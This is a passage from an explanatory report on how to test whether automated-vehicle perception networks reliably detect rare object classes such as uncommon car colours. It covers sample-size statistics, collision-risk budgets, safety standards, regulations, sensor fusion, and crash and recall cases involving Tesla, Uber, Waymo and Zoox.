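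The 299 must be different cars, because frames of the same car are not independent. If 299 frames show only ten cars, and the network either detects or misses each car throughout, the sample size is ten. With no failures among ten cars, the true share of failures could still be as high as 26 percent. The cars must also be representative of the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, because results from 299 pink hatchbacks at noon do not show how well the network detects pink vans at night.

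A test that allows no failures often rejects a network that meets the requirement:

| True share of cars persistently missed | Chance of no failure among 299 cars |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

A larger sample can support the same claim despite some failures, such as one among 473 cars or two among 628. The team has to choose in advance the sample size and the number of failures allowed, because adding cars after each failure until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

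Retraining the network and testing it again weakens the evidence, even if each test uses new cars. A network that misses exactly 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so over ten independent attempts it has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once.

### Fifty rare classes

Testing 299 objects from each of 50 rare classes takes 14,950 objects if the team can stage the encounters. In random traffic, the team can use one collection to test every class. If each class makes up 0.1 percent of traffic, 299,000 objects will include 299 from each class on average, but about half the classes will fall short by chance. Collecting about 360,000 objects would probably provide enough from all 50.

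The 95 percent confidence applies to each class separately. If the network missed exactly 1 percent of every class, the chance of at least one class passing would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the team can limit each class's chance of passing wrongly to 0.1 percent. This raises the requirement to 688 objects per class, or 34,400 in total.

Even a good network will almost certainly miss some objects. If its true miss rate is 0.1 percent in every class, a tenth of the allowed rate, the team should still expect about 15 misses among 14,950 objects, and the chance of none is about one in three million. Requiring a perfect result in every class is therefore impractical, and the team needs another way to decide which failures it can accept.

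### From miss rates to a collision budget

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The missing link*, by Salay and colleagues, sets out the part that connects a detector's errors to collisions. It starts with a limit on collisions caused by misperception and treats it as a budget to divide among hazards:

collision rate ≤ residual + Σ (exposure × miss rate × crash rate).

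The sum runs over the listed hazards, such as approaching a stopped car. Exposure is how often the hazard occurs. The miss rate is the chance of a dangerous sequence of misses during the hazard, and the crash rate is the chance that such a sequence causes a crash. The residual covers everything not on the list.

The team then breaks each miss rate down by the conditions that affect perception, including weather, lighting and an object's shape, colour and size, and weights each condition's miss rate by how often the condition occurs. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of vehicle colours from sales statistics.

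One study analysed the stopped-car hazard for PointPillars, a lidar detector, using the KITTI dataset. The vehicle drove at up to 40 km/h and processed ten frames a second. The study assumed that a crash required at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames, and it classed scenes as ordinary or crowded. The upper limits allow for sampling error at 99 percent confidence.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
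|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit on that rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Resulting chance of at least 14 misses | 0.0000115 | 0.00206 |
| Upper limit on the share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the miss rate per approach | 0.000011 | 0.000089 |

Crowded scenes had the lower measured miss rate but account for 89 percent of the total, because 67 frames are too few to estimate that rate precisely. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same measured rate, their contribution would fall below one in a million. A rare colour can likewise take up most of a budget just because the team has tested too few examples.

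The total is about one dangerous sequence per 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assumed an intersection every 500 metres with a stopped car at each one, so this rate means up to one crash per 5,000 km. They express the result as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, which looks much smaller. The result is a cautious upper limit for a worked example, and they do not claim that the detector is ready for use.

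The calculation also treats misses as independent, which Salay and colleagues acknowledge is wrong for unusual cars. Suppose a colour makes up 1 percent of cars, and the team has shown only that the network persistently misses fewer than 1 percent of cars of that colour. The colour could then add misses in up to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, approaches, which would double the total.

A budget can set a different requirement for each class. In an invented example, the vehicle meets a stopped car in its lane once per 1,000 km, as in the earlier exposure calculation, and the team allows each class one collision per 100 million km. The allowances for fifty such classes would total one collision per 2 million km.

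| Class's share of cars | Distance between encounters | Share it may persistently miss | Different cars needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 km | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,490 | 1.49 million km | 1.5% | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 million km | 10% | 29 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million km | 100% | 0 |

The team needs fewer examples of rarer classes. A random collection of about 300,000 cars would on average contain enough examples for every row. But a vehicle could meet the requirement in the last row and still hit every car of that class it meets, so the team may also want to set a minimum recall.

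### Classes that nobody listed

The residual is the hardest part of the budget to estimate. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a catalogue of crash types published by the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The catalogue covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6 percent could be a basis for estimating the residual.

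This works only if automated vehicles crash in the same ways as human drivers. Human drivers rarely overlook a car because it is pink, so their crashes may be a poor guide to what a network misses. The catalogue also doesn't divide crash types, such as hitting a stopped vehicle, by every property that might affect a detector, so the team could list a hazard and still miss a fault on pink cars.

Recorded data can provide a second estimate. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next object belongs to a kind not yet seen by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of objects. If 100,000 objects include 20 kinds that appear only once, the chance is about one in 5,000. Someone has to find and sort the objects independently of the detector, because the count would otherwise leave out objects the detector misses. The estimate also becomes outdated when new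 kinds of vehicle appear, as electric scooters did.

### What the standards ask

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers systems that cause harm without any component breaking. Abrecht and colleagues explain that a triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, the component gives an inadequate output, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. For a network that misses pink cars, the triggering condition would be the car's colour, the inadequate output would be the missing bounding box, and the dangerous behaviour would be the failure to brake.

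The standard distinguishes known scenarios from unknown ones. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires validating that the residual risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires monitoring in the field to check that estimate and identify new risks. A team that discovers a weakness in perceiving pink cars therefore has to assess it as a known condition and can no longer count it as part of the residual risk from unknown scenarios.

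UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the safety case's claims still hold once the vehicle is in service. For pink cars, one indicator could be the number of late detections per encounter. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses artificial intelligence in road vehicles and extends the safety argument to training and test data. The team has to show that those data cover the intended conditions.

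None of the three standards sets a maximum miss rate for a rare class or a minimum number of examples. A team that follows them must state and defend its own figures, but those figures may still be too lenient.

### What regulators require

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive in a lane on suitable roads and can hand control back to a person. An active system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Approval involves an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and physical tests, including one with a stationary car target blocking the lane. Passing that test with a standard target is weak evidence that the system will respond correctly to a car with unusual paint.

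For fully automated vehicles, EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and to report safety problems in service. It gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. The invented budget above allows one collision per 2 million km, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 50 km/h. This would meet the EU figure only if at most one in 250 of those collisions were fatal and nothing else caused deaths.

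American federal law does not require approval of a driving system before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and must recall vehicles or equipment with safety defects. In 2026, NHTSA aimed to finalise broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before the end of President Trump's term, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

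A standing order from NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes. When a Waymo vehicle struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company informed NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). Reporting can expose a failure quickly, but only after it has happened on the road. States can also impose their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits for driverless vehicles.

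### Safeguards while driving

How much a second type of sensor helps, and how many false alarms it adds, depends on how the software combines it with the camera. This invented example assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent:

| Rule for braking | Stopped cars missed | False alarms per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| Lidar alone | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in 10,000 | 6 |
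| Both sensors report an obstacle | 1 in 50 | Almost none |

A vehicle that brakes only when the camera and lidar both report a stopped car will miss more cars than it would with either sensor alone. Braking when either sensor reports one greatly reduces misses, but the benefit shrinks if the sensors share a weakness. If each sensor misses one stopped car in 100 and their misses are independent, the vehicle misses one in 10,000. That rises to about one in 900 if one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also makes the lidar miss the car, such as black paint at night.

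False alarms can injure people. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox said in the related recall that its software might have braked unnecessarily hard because it reacted too cautiously or wrongly anticipated a collision.

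The lidar obstacle maps described earlier, which register solid objects of any class, can also raise false alarms for steam, blowing plastic or roadside plants. Designers therefore have to filter out harmless objects, but the filter can also remove dangerous ones.

Thin barriers are hard to detect because they return few laser points. *Waymo recalls 1,200 self-driving cars following minor collisions*, in the Santa Monica Daily Press, reports a recall over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo acknowledged 16 such collisions between 2022 and the end of 2024, none with injuries. The article does not say whether the vehicles failed to detect the barriers or detected them and responded badly.

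A vehicle could use a rarity score, such as the commonality score based on a network's activations, to drive more cautiously around unfamiliar objects. Abrecht and colleagues mention monitoring for unseen data during operation as a possible safeguard. But if a vehicle passes 1,000 different cars a day and the score flags the rarest 1 percent, the vehicle will react to ten cars a day, almost all of which it would have handled correctly anyway.

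The vehicle should therefore react mildly. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the distance needed to stop under moderate braking from 24 to 15 metres, and is less likely to surprise the driver behind than an emergency stop. A score for the whole image could also reflect cars that the detector misses, but one unusual car may barely change it.

### Failures to detect an object

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. The car hit the side of the lorry's white trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and did not identify this one. It attributed the crash to the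 lorry driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, caused by relying too much on automation.

The NTSB's findings do not show that a trailer of another colour would have been detected, though the case is often used as an example of a camera missing an object because of its colour. White is a common colour, so if paint played a part, the cause was poor contrast, not rarity. The trailer was also across the road, while such braking systems were designed for rear-end collisions.

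Smoke is a different problem because it has no fixed outline and can hide other hazards. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a smoke-obscured fire scene that had no cones closing it off. It braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed under remote guidance. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles on public roads. It found no similar events in its records and reported no injuries.

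Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the head of NHTSA had warned the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. Each type of emergency scene may be rare, but driverless vehicles encounter such scenes often enough overall for the interference to form a pattern.

### Failures after detection

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was walking into the vehicle's lane.

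The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety management. Measuring the detector's recall alone would not have exposed the danger, because the system had detected the woman in good time.

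Waymo's recall over a towed vehicle also involved prediction. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo vehicle hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into another lane. Several minutes later, a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Neither collision injured anyone. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The second collision shows that a rare fault can recur within minutes when every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software.

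The pole recall followed a low-speed collision in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions for such a collision. The pole stood within the road and the map had no hard edge around it, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole was in the vehicle's intended path, and nothing else nearby would make the vehicle steer clear. The vehicle therefore detected an object but underestimated the harm of hitting it. Because the conditions had to occur together, a test that varied them one at a time would have missed the fault.

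A system can also stop detecting an object it has already found. Zoox issued a recall because a stopped or barely moving vehicle might drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

Waymo's November 2026 recall over police hand signals involved a similar loss of information. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the company's filing about a crash on 8 May at an intersection where officers were directing traffic. The vehicle stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross traffic then blocked its view of him. The intersection looked clear, and the vehicle moved off and collided with another vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. AutoSpies is a secondary source, but The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual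 traffic control* also reports that the vehicle followed the officer's directions before losing sight of him.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report that probably describes the same event, although the exact day is redacted. A Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped where police were directing traffic, then entered the intersection once the cross traffic had cleared. The recorded speed was 8 mph and nobody reported an injury. A better detector might not have helped here, because the vehicle needed to keep applying the instruction to stop.

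In other cases, the vehicle recognised the hazard but responded wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo vehicles that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes vehicles that entered motorway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The review behind that recall covered 13 incidents, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

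Manufacturers write the recall reports themselves, and the reports on the towed pickup and the pole have no entry under "cause". These reports are good evidence of what happened and which software changed, but weaker evidence of why a network or planner failed.

### Correcting a failure in service

A company can restrict where its vehicles drive while it works on a correction. Waymo stopped using American motorways after a series of incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none with collisions or injuries. The two recalls that November each covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had completed the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on closed lanes. Such a restriction is practical for motorways, but a vehicle can't avoid every road where it might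 meet a pink car.

Software updates can introduce failures as well as correct them. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, some vehicles that had stopped for a school bus drove on while its stop signals were still active, because the software classified them as blocking the bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo identified the first known case through field monitoring and had updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 police citations but no collisions.

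A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's late-2025 school-bus update had worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. A team should therefore repeat its old rare-class tests after every update, including changes to prediction or planning that don't alter the detector.

Confirming through normal driving that a correction worked can take a long time. If a failure occurred once per million kilometres before the correction, the fleet must drive about 3 million kilometres without another one before the team can be 95 percent confident that the rate has fallen at all. For something as unusual as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, staged and simulated encounters provide evidence much sooner.

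### No official case involving an uncommon car colour

None of the investigations and recalls described here attributes a crash to an uncommon car colour, but such a crash may still have happened. To establish colour as the cause, an investigator would have to record it and show that the system detects the same car in another colour under the same conditions. Recall reports that leave the cause blank would not reveal such a link.

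The distance robotaxis have already driven provides some evidence against a very large effect. Waymo had reported more than 50 million autonomous miles (about 80 million km) by the time of its 2025 recall over gates and chains. If its vehicles had persistently missed half of all pink cars, they would have hit about 27 stopped ones, given the British share of pink cars and the encounter rate assumed earlier. Sixteen collisions with barriers were enough to lead to a recall, so a pattern of that size would probably have been noticed. If the vehicles had missed only 1 percent of pink cars, we would expect about 0.5 collisions, too few to reveal a problem.
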